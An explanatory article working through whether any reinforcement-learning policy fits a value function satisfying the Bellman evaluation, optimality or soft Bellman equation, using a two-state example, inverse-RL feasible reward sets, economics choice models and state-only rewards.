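# Is a policy trained by reinforcement learning always consistent with a value function that satisfies the Bellman equation?

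## What do policy, value function and Bellman equation mean, and what is being asked?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. It produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Researchers compare policies using a value function, which gives the reward a policy is expected to collect from each situation onward. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates the value of a situation to the values of the situations that may follow it.

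Some training methods learn a value function and derive the policy from it by choosing the action with the highest value in each situation. Others adjust the policy directly, so the finished system need not contain a value function. The question is whether someone could always construct one afterward that satisfies the Bellman equation and explains what the policy does. The answer can be yes, no or sometimes, depending on which Bellman equation is meant and what the reward may depend on.

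### Environments, rewards and policies

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $T(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. The transition rule gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action.

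In the most general case, the reward depends on the state, the action and the next state. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) averages over the possible next states, which leaves a reward $R(s,a)$ that depends only on state and action. This loses nothing relevant to choosing a policy, because only expected reward matters.

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A run with rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ has the return $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of $1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + \dots = 2$.

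A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if one action in each state has probability 1, and stochastic otherwise. Under this definition, the probabilities depend only on the current state, not on earlier states and actions or the time step.

Skalse and colleagues use an environment small enough to check by hand. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also called 0 and 1. Each action leads to the state with the same number. The process starts in either state with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies: "always go to 0", "always go to 1", "stay" (remain in the current state) and "swap" (move to the other state every time). Suppose the reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, whatever the action.

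### The two Bellman equations

Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the expected return of a process that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. Any return splits into the first reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next state onward. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman evaluation equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the expected reward now plus the discounted expected value of the next state, with the given policy choosing the actions.

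For "swap" this becomes two equations, $V(0) = 0 + \tfrac12 V(1)$ and $V(1) = 1 + \tfrac12 V(0)$. Substituting the first into the second gives $V(1) = 1 + \tfrac14 V(1)$, so $V(1) = 4/3$ and $V(0) = 2/3$. The rewards from state 1 are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and their discounted sum is $1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + \dots = 4/3$, which matches $V(1)$.

The evaluation equation has a solution for every policy, not just "swap". It is a system of linear equations, one for each state. *Bellman Equations and Optimal Policies*, a university course text from HTW Dresden, explains that every policy has a value function because the discounted sum that defines it converges. This includes stochastic policies. For example, a policy that tosses a fair coin at every step in the two-state environment has the values 1/2 and 3/2.

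The Bellman optimality equation replaces the policy's action with the best available one:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\Big]$$

The Bellman optimality equation contains no policy. Its solution, $V^*$, is the highest expected return that any policy can reach from each state. Machado, in lecture slides for a University of Alberta course, states the standard result that at least one policy is as good as or better than every other from all states at once. $V^*$ is therefore the value function of a single policy, and it satisfies the evaluation equation for that policy too.

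In the example, the optimality equation is $V(0) = \tfrac12 \max\{V(0), V(1)\}$ and $V(1) = 1 + \tfrac12 \max\{V(0), V(1)\}$. $V(1)$ is larger than $V(0)$ by 1, so both maxima equal $V(1)$. Then $V(1) = 1 + \tfrac12 V(1)$, which gives $V(1) = 2$ and $V(0) = 1$.

The equation has only one solution. Suppose it had two, and let $D$ be the largest difference between them at any state. The next state's value appears on the right-hand side only multiplied by $\gamma$, so the two right-hand sides differ by at most $\gamma D$. Each right-hand side equals its left-hand side, so $D \le \gamma D$, which means $D = 0$ because $\gamma < 1$. The same shrinking gives a way to compute the solution. Starting from the guess (0, 0) for the two states, repeatedly applying the right-hand side gives (0, 1), (1/2, 3/2), (3/4, 7/4) and so on, with the largest error halving each time on the way to (1, 2).

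Now put the values of "swap" into the optimality equation. At state 0 it holds, since $\tfrac12 \cdot 4/3 = 2/3$. At state 1 it fails: staying there would give $1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 4/3 = 5/3$, which is more than 4/3. The figure 5/3 is the return from staying in state 1 once and swapping forever after, so even a single departure from the policy pays. (The best possible return from state 1 is higher still, at 2.)

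| Policy | V(0) | V(1) | Evaluation equation | Optimality equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to 0 | 0 | 1 | holds | fails in both states |
| Always go to 1 | 1 | 2 | holds | holds |
| Stay | 0 | 2 | holds | fails in state 0 |
| Swap | 2/3 | 4/3 | holds | fails in state 1 |

Both equations are local conditions, so checking one at a given state requires looking only at that state and the states that can follow it. *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, an essay on what coherence means for agents, compares a value function to a cache, a store of results that a program keeps to avoid recomputing them. If a stored list of Fibonacci numbers has 3, 5 and 11 in a row, one of the entries is wrong, and this is clear without seeing the rest of the list. Likewise, if a value function breaks the optimality equation at one state, that is enough to show that it is wrong somewhere.

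Choosing an action requires a value for each action as well as for each state. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ in state $s$, where $V$ gives the expected return from the next state onwards: $Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$. Under the optimal values of the example, $Q(0,0) = 1/2$, $Q(0,1) = 1$, $Q(1,0) = 3/2$ and $Q(1,1) = 2$, so going to state 1 is better by 1/2 from either state.

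### When does a policy fit a value function?

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes a looser and a stricter sense in which a policy can fit the value function that solves the Bellman optimality equation for some reward. The two senses differ only in how they treat ties between actions.

A policy is weakly consistent with the value function if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest $Q(s,a)$ in its state. If several actions tie for best, the policy may take any of them. A policy is strictly consistent if it takes all the best actions with positive probability and no others, so it must randomise wherever there is a tie. A deterministic policy can therefore be strictly consistent only with a value function that has exactly one best action in every state. In the example, "Always go to 1" is strictly consistent because going to 1 is the only best action in both states.

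If the reward is zero everywhere, the optimality equation has the solution $V(0) = V(1) = 0$, under which every action is equally good. All four deterministic policies and every stochastic policy are then weakly consistent with this solution. A value function that makes every available action equally good is called trivial. A question about weak consistency has to exclude trivial value functions explicitly, because otherwise the answer is yes for every policy and therefore uninformative. Strict consistency mostly avoids this problem, because the only policies strictly consistent with a trivial value function are those that give every action nonzero probability in every state.

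The trivial case also includes some value functions that give states different values. Let $V(0) = 1$ and $V(1) = 2$, as in the example, but with the rewards $R(0,0) = 1/2$, $R(0,1) = 0$, $R(1,0) = 3/2$ and $R(1,1) = 1$. Then both actions in state 0 have the action value 1 and both actions in state 1 have the action value 2. The rewards cancel the advantage of moving to the better state, so no policy does better than any other. If the reward depends only on the state, it cannot cancel this advantage in the two-state environment, so the only trivial value functions there are those with $V(0) = V(1)$.

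### Where the question comes from, and four ways to read it

In *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (March 2024), Xu, Ngo and Soto proposed a way to measure coherence, which they define as how far a policy looks like the behaviour of something that pursues a goal. They note that every policy is optimal for some reward on states and actions, so calling a policy coherent whenever it is optimal for some reward function would exclude nothing. They instead measure coherence as the probability of getting the policy by drawing a reward function at random and then picking one of its optimal policies, divided by the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random.

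John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a different check in a comment under that post on the forum LessWrong. If training produces a value function, one can test directly whether it obeys the Bellman equation. If training produces only a policy, one can ask whether there is any value function that is consistent with the policy and satisfies the equation. (The comment circulates in copies that omit its author; the sequel to the post, *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, credits the idea to Wentworth by name.)

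One of the post's authors replied that the answer is always yes, since the setting starts with a policy and an environment and leaves the rewards open. Wentworth answered that this is true only if the equation has a term for immediate payoff at every step, and that for long-range goals this term should be zero, with the values coming entirely from some much later outcome. Some policies then fail the check. Wentworth's example, which is the same as "swap", was a policy that moves from state A to state B when it could have stayed in A, and from B to A when it could have stayed in B. Unless the two states are worth the same, the first choice implies that B is worth more than A and the second that A is worth more than B, so no assignment of values allows both. Wentworth proposed to rule out the exception with a non-triviality requirement.

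Both were right because they had different equations in mind. The question "is the policy consistent with a value function that satisfies the Bellman equation?" has at least four readings.

The question may be whether the policy has its own value function that satisfies the evaluation equation. Every policy has one. In the example, "swap" has values 4/3 and 2/3, and "always go to 0", which earns as little as possible, has values too. So we can't infer from a yes on this reading that the policy is good or aims at anything.

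The question may instead be about the optimality equation with the reward used in training. Only optimal policies are consistent with that equation, and there are two equivalent ways to check a policy. One is to compute the policy's value function and see whether it satisfies the optimality equation. The other is to solve the optimality equation for $V^*$ and see whether the policy takes only actions that are best under $V^*$. If it does, $V^*$ satisfies the evaluation equation for that policy, and since that equation also has only one solution, $V^*$ must be the policy's value function. With the example's reward, "swap", "stay" and "always go to 0" all fail both checks.

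Under a much more generous reading, the optimality equation still applies, but the questioner can choose any function of state and action as the reward. Every deterministic policy then passes. For instance, a reward of 1 for moving and 0 for staying put makes "swap" the best policy. However, Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of the four deterministic policies. When each policy's value is averaged over the two starting states, the values of "always go to 0" and "always go to 1" add up to one and a half times the value of "stay" plus half the value of "swap", whatever the reward. So no reward can rank both "always go to 0" and "always go to 1" above both "stay" and "swap".

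Wentworth's reading lies between the last two. The questioner may still choose the reward, but only from a restricted class. The reward may have to depend on the state alone, or be zero until the process ends, as in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024), where only the state at a final time counts. "Swap" fails under a state-only reward for the reason Wentworth gave. Both states offer the same two destinations, but the policy picks state 1 from one and state 0 from the other, so the two destinations must be equally good. That leaves only the trivial value function.

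## Does every policy fit some value function if the reward can be chosen freely?

Yes, every policy is optimal for some reward if the reward can be any function of state and action. The policy then fits the solution of the Bellman optimality equation for that reward. In fact, for any policy and any value function, there is a reward that makes the value function correct and the policy optimal.

### The evaluation equation has exactly one solution

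Whatever the reward is, the value function of a policy satisfies the evaluation equation, and no other function does. To see why, fix a policy and let $P$ be the matrix of its transition probabilities, so that the entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ when the policy acts. Let $r$ be the list of expected rewards, one for each state. The evaluation equation becomes $V = r + \gamma P V$, or

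$$(I - \gamma P)\,V = r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The second form assumes that $I - \gamma P$ has an inverse, which it always does when $\gamma < 1$. Suppose that $(I - \gamma P)x = 0$, or $x = \gamma P x$. Every entry of $Px$ is an average of the entries of $x$, so the shrinking argument used for the optimality equation applies here too and gives $x = 0$. A square matrix that sends nothing but the zero vector to zero has an inverse.

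The inverse also has a concrete meaning. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, write it as the series $I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots$. The entries of $P^t$ are the probabilities of being in each state after $t$ steps, so the entries of the inverse are expected numbers of visits, with later visits discounted. For "swap" in the two-state example,

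$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - \tfrac12 P)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4/3 & 2/3 \\ 2/3 & 4/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row means that a process starting in state 1 makes 2/3 discounted visits to state 0 and 4/3 to state 1. Multiplying the matrix by the reward $r = (0, 1)$ gives the values 2/3 and 4/3, as before.

The discount below 1 and the bounded reward both matter. At $\gamma = 1$, the matrix $I - P$ sends every constant vector to zero, so adding the same number to every value in a solution gives another solution. With infinitely many states, the argument works for bounded rewards if we consider only bounded value functions. For example, in an endless chain where state $n$ leads to state $n+1$ and the reward is always 0, the correct value is 0 everywhere, but with $\gamma = 0.5$ the unbounded function $V(n) = 2^n$ also satisfies $V(n) = \tfrac12 V(n+1)$.

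If the reward can be chosen freely, any list of numbers $V$ can be the value function of any policy, because the formula can be solved for the rewards that produce it, $r = (I - \gamma P)V$. The optimality equation looks more demanding, because the policy's actions must also be at least as good as all the others.

### A reward that makes any policy optimal

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment, every policy is optimal for some reward. In their Proposition 3, the reward is 0 for each action the policy takes with positive probability in the current state, and −1 for every other action. No reward is positive, so no policy can have a return above 0. The given policy never takes an action with reward −1, so its return is 0 from every state, and it is optimal.

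We can also check this in the Bellman optimality equation. If $V(s) = 0$ for every state, the next state contributes nothing, so $Q(s,a)$ is 0 for the actions the policy uses and −1 for the rest. The maximum in each state is 0, as the equation requires, and the best actions are exactly those the policy takes. The policy is therefore strictly consistent with this value function, whatever the transition probabilities are.

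For "swap" the reward is 0 for changing state and −1 for staying put. "Stay" then has a return of −2 from either state. "Always go to 0" has a return of −2 from state 0, where it remains forever, and −1 from state 1, because its penalties begin one step later. "Always go to 1" has a return of −1 from state 0 and −2 from state 1. A stochastic policy that sometimes stays put has a positive probability of incurring a penalty, so its expected return is below 0 from at least one state. "Swap" has a return of 0 from both states, so it is the only optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues note that this construction can make any chosen deterministic policy the only optimal one.

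In an earlier version of the result, by Leike and colleagues in 2018, both the policy and the reward can depend on the whole history. Proposition 3 shows that if the policy depends only on the current state, the reward doesn't need to depend on the whole history.

### Why a policy that randomises is optimal only through ties

The expected return of a stochastic policy from a state is an average of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions it may take there. This average equals the maximum $Q(s,a)$ only if all of those actions have the maximum value. A stochastic policy can therefore be optimal only if the actions it uses in each state are equally good, and always choosing one of them would do just as well.

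A policy that swaps with probability 0.9 and stays with probability 0.1 in both states uses every action, so it can be optimal only if the two actions in each state have the same value. The reward from Proposition 3 is 0 everywhere for this policy. Other rewards also make it optimal, but they all make every other policy optimal too, so this policy is consistent only with trivial value functions.

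Every policy fits some value function if trivial value functions count. If only non-trivial ones count, a policy fits one if and only if there is at least one state in which it never takes some available action. Giving that action a reward of −1 in that state and everything else a reward of 0 produces a non-trivial value function. For example, a policy that always moves from state 0 to state 1 and tosses a coin to choose its action in state 1 fits a non-trivial value function, because the reward can penalise staying in state 0. Every deterministic policy also fits one, provided that some state offers a choice of actions.

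Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) point out in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that whether a policy is optimal for a reward depends on which actions it ever takes, not how often it takes them. A policy that swaps with probability 0.9 and one that swaps with probability 0.5 are optimal for exactly the same rewards, so ordinary optimality can't explain why the probability is 0.9.

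### Any value function will do

Proposition 3 provides one reward for each policy, with a value function of 0 everywhere. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer a reward from observed behaviour, have worked out all the others. They call the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal the feasible reward set. (*Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes it as the entire set of objectives an expert may be optimising, and shows that it is hard to estimate when there are many states.)

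Metelli and colleagues give the set an explicit form in their 2021 paper. A reward belongs to it if and only if one can write it as

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - A(s,a),$$

where $V$ is any function of the state, and $A(s,a)$ is 0 for the actions the policy takes and 0 or more for the others. $A$ is the loss from taking an action once instead of following the policy.

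To prove this, first suppose that $r$ was computed from some choice of $V$ and $A$. Moving the next state's value to the other side gives $r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)V(s') = V(s) - A(s,a)$. The left-hand side is the action value $Q(s,a)$. Its maximum over actions is $V(s)$, because $A$ is never negative and is 0 for the policy's own actions. So $V$ solves the optimality equation and the policy takes only optimal actions. Second, suppose that the policy is optimal for some reward. Let $V$ be the optimal value function and $A(s,a)$ be $V(s) - Q(s,a)$. The formula then gives that same reward.

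If we add up the discounted rewards over a whole run, the terms with $V$ cancel in pairs. The first step contributes $V(s_0) - \gamma V(s_1)$, the second contributes $\gamma V(s_1) - \gamma^2 V(s_2)$, and so on, until only $V(s_0)$ is left. (In a random environment, the cancellation holds on average.) Every policy therefore has an expected return of $V(s_0)$ minus the expected discounted sum of its losses. The given policy has no losses, so no policy can do better, whatever $V$ is. Reward shaping, a method for speeding up training, relies on the same cancellation to change the rewards without changing which policies are optimal.

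The optimal values in the original example are $V(0) = 1$ and $V(1) = 2$. With these values and $A = 0$ throughout, the formula gives the rewards of the earlier trivial case, shown in the first row of the table below. Subtracting 1/2 from one action's reward in each state makes the other action best in that state.

| Only optimal policy | R(0,0) | R(0,1) | R(1,0) | R(1,1) | V(0) | V(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
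| None (all tie) | 1/2 | 0 | 3/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always go to 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Always go to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Stay | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Swap | 0 | 0 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

The row for "always go to 1" gives the original reward. For "swap", leaving state 1 has value $3/2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 2$ and staying there has value $1/2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 3/2$, so leaving is optimal because its higher reward outweighs the lower value of the next state. All four policies fit the same value function, and each would fit any other value function if the rewards were changed accordingly. The Bellman optimality equation alone therefore doesn't rule out any combination of a policy and a value function.

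Making $A$ strictly positive for all unused actions leaves the given policy as the only optimal one if that policy is deterministic. If the policy randomises between two actions, any other mixture of the same two is just as good. Metelli and colleagues state the result without this qualification in their 2021 paper.

Bounding the reward, fixing the discount factor or adding a time limit does not rule out any more policies. If the reward must lie between −1 and 1, multiplying $V$ and $A$ by the same small positive number brings all the rewards into that range. This rescales the value function but leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The discount factor can be fixed because the formula works for any $\gamma$ below 1. (*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the feasible set to pairs of a reward and a discount factor, for when the discount is unknown.) For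 time limits, *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) extends the formula to processes that end after a fixed number of steps, with a separate reward and value function for each step. The formula printed there has a plus sign before the next state's value, where the Bellman equation requires a minus. Metelli and colleagues print the minus sign in their 2023 restatement.

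The feasible set is also large. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) count as many dimensions for a deterministic policy as there are state-action pairs. In the two-state example, a reward consists of four numbers, and the formula for "swap" also has four free numbers, two values and two losses. If both losses are positive, small changes to any of the four rewards leave "swap" optimal. The policy that swaps with probability 0.9 has no unused actions and so no losses to choose, which leaves only the two values free. Almost any change to a reward in that smaller set makes one action better than the other in some state, so the policy is no longer optimal.

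Every policy has a feasible set, but some policies have a larger share of the possible rewards than others. Lazzati and Metelli prove this with an environment of two states and two actions, where the process can stay in the first state or move permanently to the second. Suppose the four rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and the discount factor approaches 1. A policy that stays in the first state, and would take a particular action in the second, is then optimal with probability 1/6, because three of the rewards must fall in one of six possible orders. Equal shares among the four deterministic policies would give it 1/4. The coherence measure of Xu, Ngo and Soto depends on differences of this kind. But the shares depend on how the rewards are drawn. Lazzati and Metelli construct a range of rewards in which all deterministic policies have equal shares, by limiting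 the values and advantages instead of the rewards themselves.

They also compute the average reward over the part of the feasible set that lies in this range. After rescaling, it is 1 for the policy's action and 0 for any other action, in every state that the policy visits. Apart from a constant, this is the reward in Proposition 3, which merely lists what the policy does. Lazzati and Metelli then used the average reward to plan in a second environment, a 10-by-10 grid in which the arrow actions moved the opposite way. The new policy tended to repeat the old actions, even though they now led somewhere else.

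### Policies that randomise by design

Many training methods reward randomness as well as performance. At each step the policy then receives $r(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, where $\alpha > 0$ sets the weight of the second term. The expected value of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ is the entropy of the policy in that state, a measure of how unpredictable its choice is. The corresponding optimality condition is the soft Bellman equation:

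$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The first expression is a smoothed maximum. For two actions worth 1 and 2, it gives about 2.31 at $\alpha = 1$ and 2.00 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

To see why this is the right replacement for the maximum, define $p(a) = \exp((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\alpha)$ in a given state. These numbers are positive, and the equation for $V$ ensures that they sum to 1, so they are probabilities. Since $Q(s,a) = V(s) + \alpha \log p(a)$, a policy $\pi$ scores

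$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)\big] = V(s) - \alpha \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{p(a)}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and $p$, which is never negative and is 0 only when the two are equal. So the best possible score is $V(s)$, and a policy reaches it only by choosing actions with the probabilities $p$. The soft optimum is always a single policy, and it gives every action positive probability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof by Haarnoja and colleagues that the soft action values are also unique for each reward.

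Finding a reward for a given policy now takes one line. The optimum satisfies $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Writing out $Q$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

We can check this by computing $r$ from any function $V$ and any policy $\pi$ that gives every action positive probability. Then $Q(s,a) = V(s) + \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, so $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$ equals $\exp(V(s)/\alpha)$ times $\pi(a \mid s)$. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the smoothed maximum is $V(s)$, as the soft Bellman equation requires. Lazzati and Metelli state that no other rewards have this property, and that $V$ is the only free choice.

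Take the policy that swaps with probability 0.9, with $\alpha = 1$ and $V = 0$. The reward for swapping is $\log 0.9 \approx -0.105$, and the reward for staying put is $\log 0.1 \approx -2.303$. Including the entropy term, the policy scores exactly 0 per step on average. A policy that always swaps scores −0.105, because it has no entropy, and one that tosses a fair coin scores about −0.511, because it stays put too often. With $V = (1, 2)$ instead, the rewards are

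- −1.803 for staying in state 0 and −0.105 for leaving it,
- −1.303 for staying in state 1 and 1.395 for leaving it,

and the same policy is again the only optimum. The number 0.9, which ordinary optimality could only permit, now follows from the rewards.

"Swap" does not fit this equation, since $\log 0$ is minus infinity and no finite reward can bring the probability of staying put down to 0. A finite reward can bring it as close to 0 as one likes, and a probability of 0.001 needs a reward of about −6.9. In some methods the second term rewards closeness to a reference policy instead of randomness, as in the training of language models, where a single reward often covers a whole answer. The formula then contains $\alpha \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of $\alpha \log \pi$, and the rest of the argument is the same.

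A third possibility keeps the ordinary optimality equation but assumes that the policy follows it imperfectly. A Boltzmann-rational policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\beta)$, where $Q^*$ is the ordinary optimal action value and $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this model can also fit any policy that gives every action positive probability, again with any $V$. In the reward, $\beta \log\left(\pi(a \mid s)/\max_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\right)$ replaces the term $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$. With $\beta = 1$ and $V = 0$, swapping has a reward of 0 and staying put has a reward of $\log(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.197$. The 0.9 policy is Boltzmann-rational for this reward but not optimal, since always swapping would earn more.

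### The same result in economics

Economists know this freedom from dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person repeatedly chooses from a short list of options, such as keeping an old machine or replacing it, and weighs utility now against discounted utility later. In each period, each option's utility includes a random component that the person sees and the economist does not. The choices therefore look random to the economist, even though the person always takes the best option. If the random components are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a standard assumption, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as the soft-optimal policy. The value function then satisfies the soft Bellman equation, apart from a constant for the average of the random components. Skalse and colleagues mention the connection in their 2023 paper and note that economists have studied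 extensively what can be inferred about utility from choices.

Hotz and Miller proved in 1993 that the choice probabilities determine the differences in value between the options, and their result covers many noise distributions besides the Gumbel. Rust showed in 1994 that the utilities themselves remain undetermined, essentially because $V$ can be chosen freely, as explained above. Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that once the economist has fixed the discount factor, the noise distribution and the utility of one reference option in every state, exactly one set of utilities for the other options reproduces the observed probabilities. Such a set exists whatever the probabilities are, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen.

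In the Gumbel case this follows from the first result of this section. Let the reference option be $a_0$, with utility 0. Putting $r(s,a_0) = 0$ into the formula for the reward gives

$$V(s) = -\alpha \log \pi(a_0 \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a_0)\,V(s').$$

This is the evaluation equation for a policy that always chooses $a_0$, with $-\alpha \log \pi(a_0 \mid s)$ as the reward, so it has exactly one solution. $V$ then determines the remaining utilities.

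The inferred utilities depend heavily on the choice of reference option. For the 0.9 policy with $\alpha = 1$, if staying put has utility 0 in both states, then $V = 4.605$ in both, and swapping has a utility of 2.197, the logarithm of the odds of 9 to 1. If going to state 0 has utility 0 instead, then $V(0) = 4.605$ and $V(1) = 2.408$. Moving from state 0 to state 1 now has a utility of 3.296, and staying in state 1 has a utility of −1.099. An economist would conclude from the first set of utilities that the person likes change, and from the second that the person likes to enter state 1 but not to remain there, even though both sets predict exactly the same choices in this environment.

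Since suitable utilities exist for every discount factor, we can't infer the discount factor from the choices either. To infer it, Magnac and Thesmar had to restrict the utilities further, for example by assuming that some variable affects what happens next but not the utility of the current choice.

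## What if the reward may depend only on states or on the final outcome?

Under either restriction, some policies are consistent only with trivial value functions, because the reward can no longer depend directly on the action. A state-only reward is the same whichever action the policy takes, and a final-outcome reward is zero until the process ends. One action can then be better than another only because it leads to better states, so the policy's choices in different states must be consistent about which states are better.

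### State-only rewards

If the reward depends only on the state, the Bellman optimality equation becomes

$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The reward now stands outside the maximum, so we can solve for it:

$$R(s) = V(s) - \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Any list of numbers $V$, one for each state, is the optimal value function for the reward $R$ computed from it, because $V$ satisfies the optimality equation for $R$ by construction and the equation has only one solution. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state therefore doesn't rule out any value function.

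Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use this formula to change the discount factor while keeping the same optimal policies. They solve the optimality equation at the first discount factor, then put the resulting $V$ and the second discount factor into the formula. This gives a new reward with the same values and optimal policies. In the two-state example, the values $V(0) = 1$ and $V(1) = 2$ give the rewards 0 and 1 at $\gamma = 0.5$, and −0.8 and 0.2 at $\gamma = 0.9$. "Always go to 1" is the only optimal policy in both cases.

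The restriction does rule out some combinations of a value function and a policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is $R(s)$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state, and $R(s)$ is the same for every action. A policy is therefore weakly consistent with $V$ if and only if

$$\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,b)\,V(s')$$

for every state $s$, every action $a$ that the policy takes there and every available action $b$. With deterministic transitions, this means that the policy always moves to the next state with the highest $V$. Neither the reward nor the discount factor appears in the condition.

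Both states of the example offer the same choice between going to 0 and going to 1. If $V(1)$ is larger than $V(0)$, going to 1 is the only best action in both states, so "always go to 1" is strictly consistent with $V$ and the other three policies are not even weakly consistent with it. If $V(0)$ is larger, the same holds for "always go to 0". "Stay" and "swap" each go to 0 from one state and to 1 from the other, so they are weakly consistent with $V$ only if the two values are equal.

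Turner and colleagues found the same thing in a pair of states where the process can remain in either state or alternate between them. No state-only reward makes alternating the only optimal behaviour, because remaining in the state with the higher reward always collects at least as much. This result requires that the process can remain in the higher-reward state. In another pair in their environment, only one state has a self-loop, an action that leads back to the same state. If the other state has the higher reward, alternating is optimal, because a policy can visit that state at most every second step.

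It doesn't matter whether the reward comes from the state the process leaves or the state it enters. In the second case, a policy should choose the action that gives the next state the highest expected $W$, where $W(s) = R(s) + \gamma V(s)$. Substituting this into the optimality equation gives $W(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,W(s')$, which is the equation for the first case with $W$ in place of $V$.

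### What state-only rewards can reveal

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result from single policies to sets of policies. Turner calls a policy greedy for a reward if it always maximizes the expected reward at the next state and ignores later rewards. Theorem F.21 takes a state-only reward $R$ and a discount factor, and considers the set of all deterministic policies that are optimal for them. For every other discount factor, there is a reward with the same set of optimal policies. There is also a reward for which this is the set of greedy policies. The proof uses the value function $V$ of $R$. The optimal policies for $R$ are the greedy policies for $V$, and the formula for $R(s)$ turns $V$ back into a reward at any discount factor.

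We therefore can't infer from such a policy how far ahead it plans. "Always go to 1" may be maximising a sum of rewards over a long future, or only the reward of the next state.

State-only rewards also allow fewer patterns of ties. With an unrestricted reward, the set of best actions in each state of the example can be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}, independently of the other state, so there are nine possible sets of optimal policies. With a state-only reward, the best actions must be the same in both states, so there are only three. For instance, "always go to 1" and "swap" can't be the only two optimal policies, because they would have to tie in state 1, which requires $V(0) = V(1)$, and then all four policies tie.

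When transitions are random, an action leads to a lottery over next states, so the policy's choices rank lotteries. When a policy chooses one option over another that was available, it has a revealed preference for the first. Turner proves (Theorem F.24) that if a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some state-only reward, then the states can be assigned numbers whose expected values agree with all the set's revealed preferences. His example of a set that fails this condition contains a single policy, which can reach the same two destinations from two different states but chooses a different one from each, the same conflict as in "swap".

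Turner conjectures a converse, that if such numbers exist, every policy in the set is greedy for them. This follows directly from his definitions. In each state, a policy in the set uses one of the available lotteries. This lottery ranks at least as high as every alternative there under the set's revealed preferences, so its expected value is at least as high too, which makes the policy greedy.

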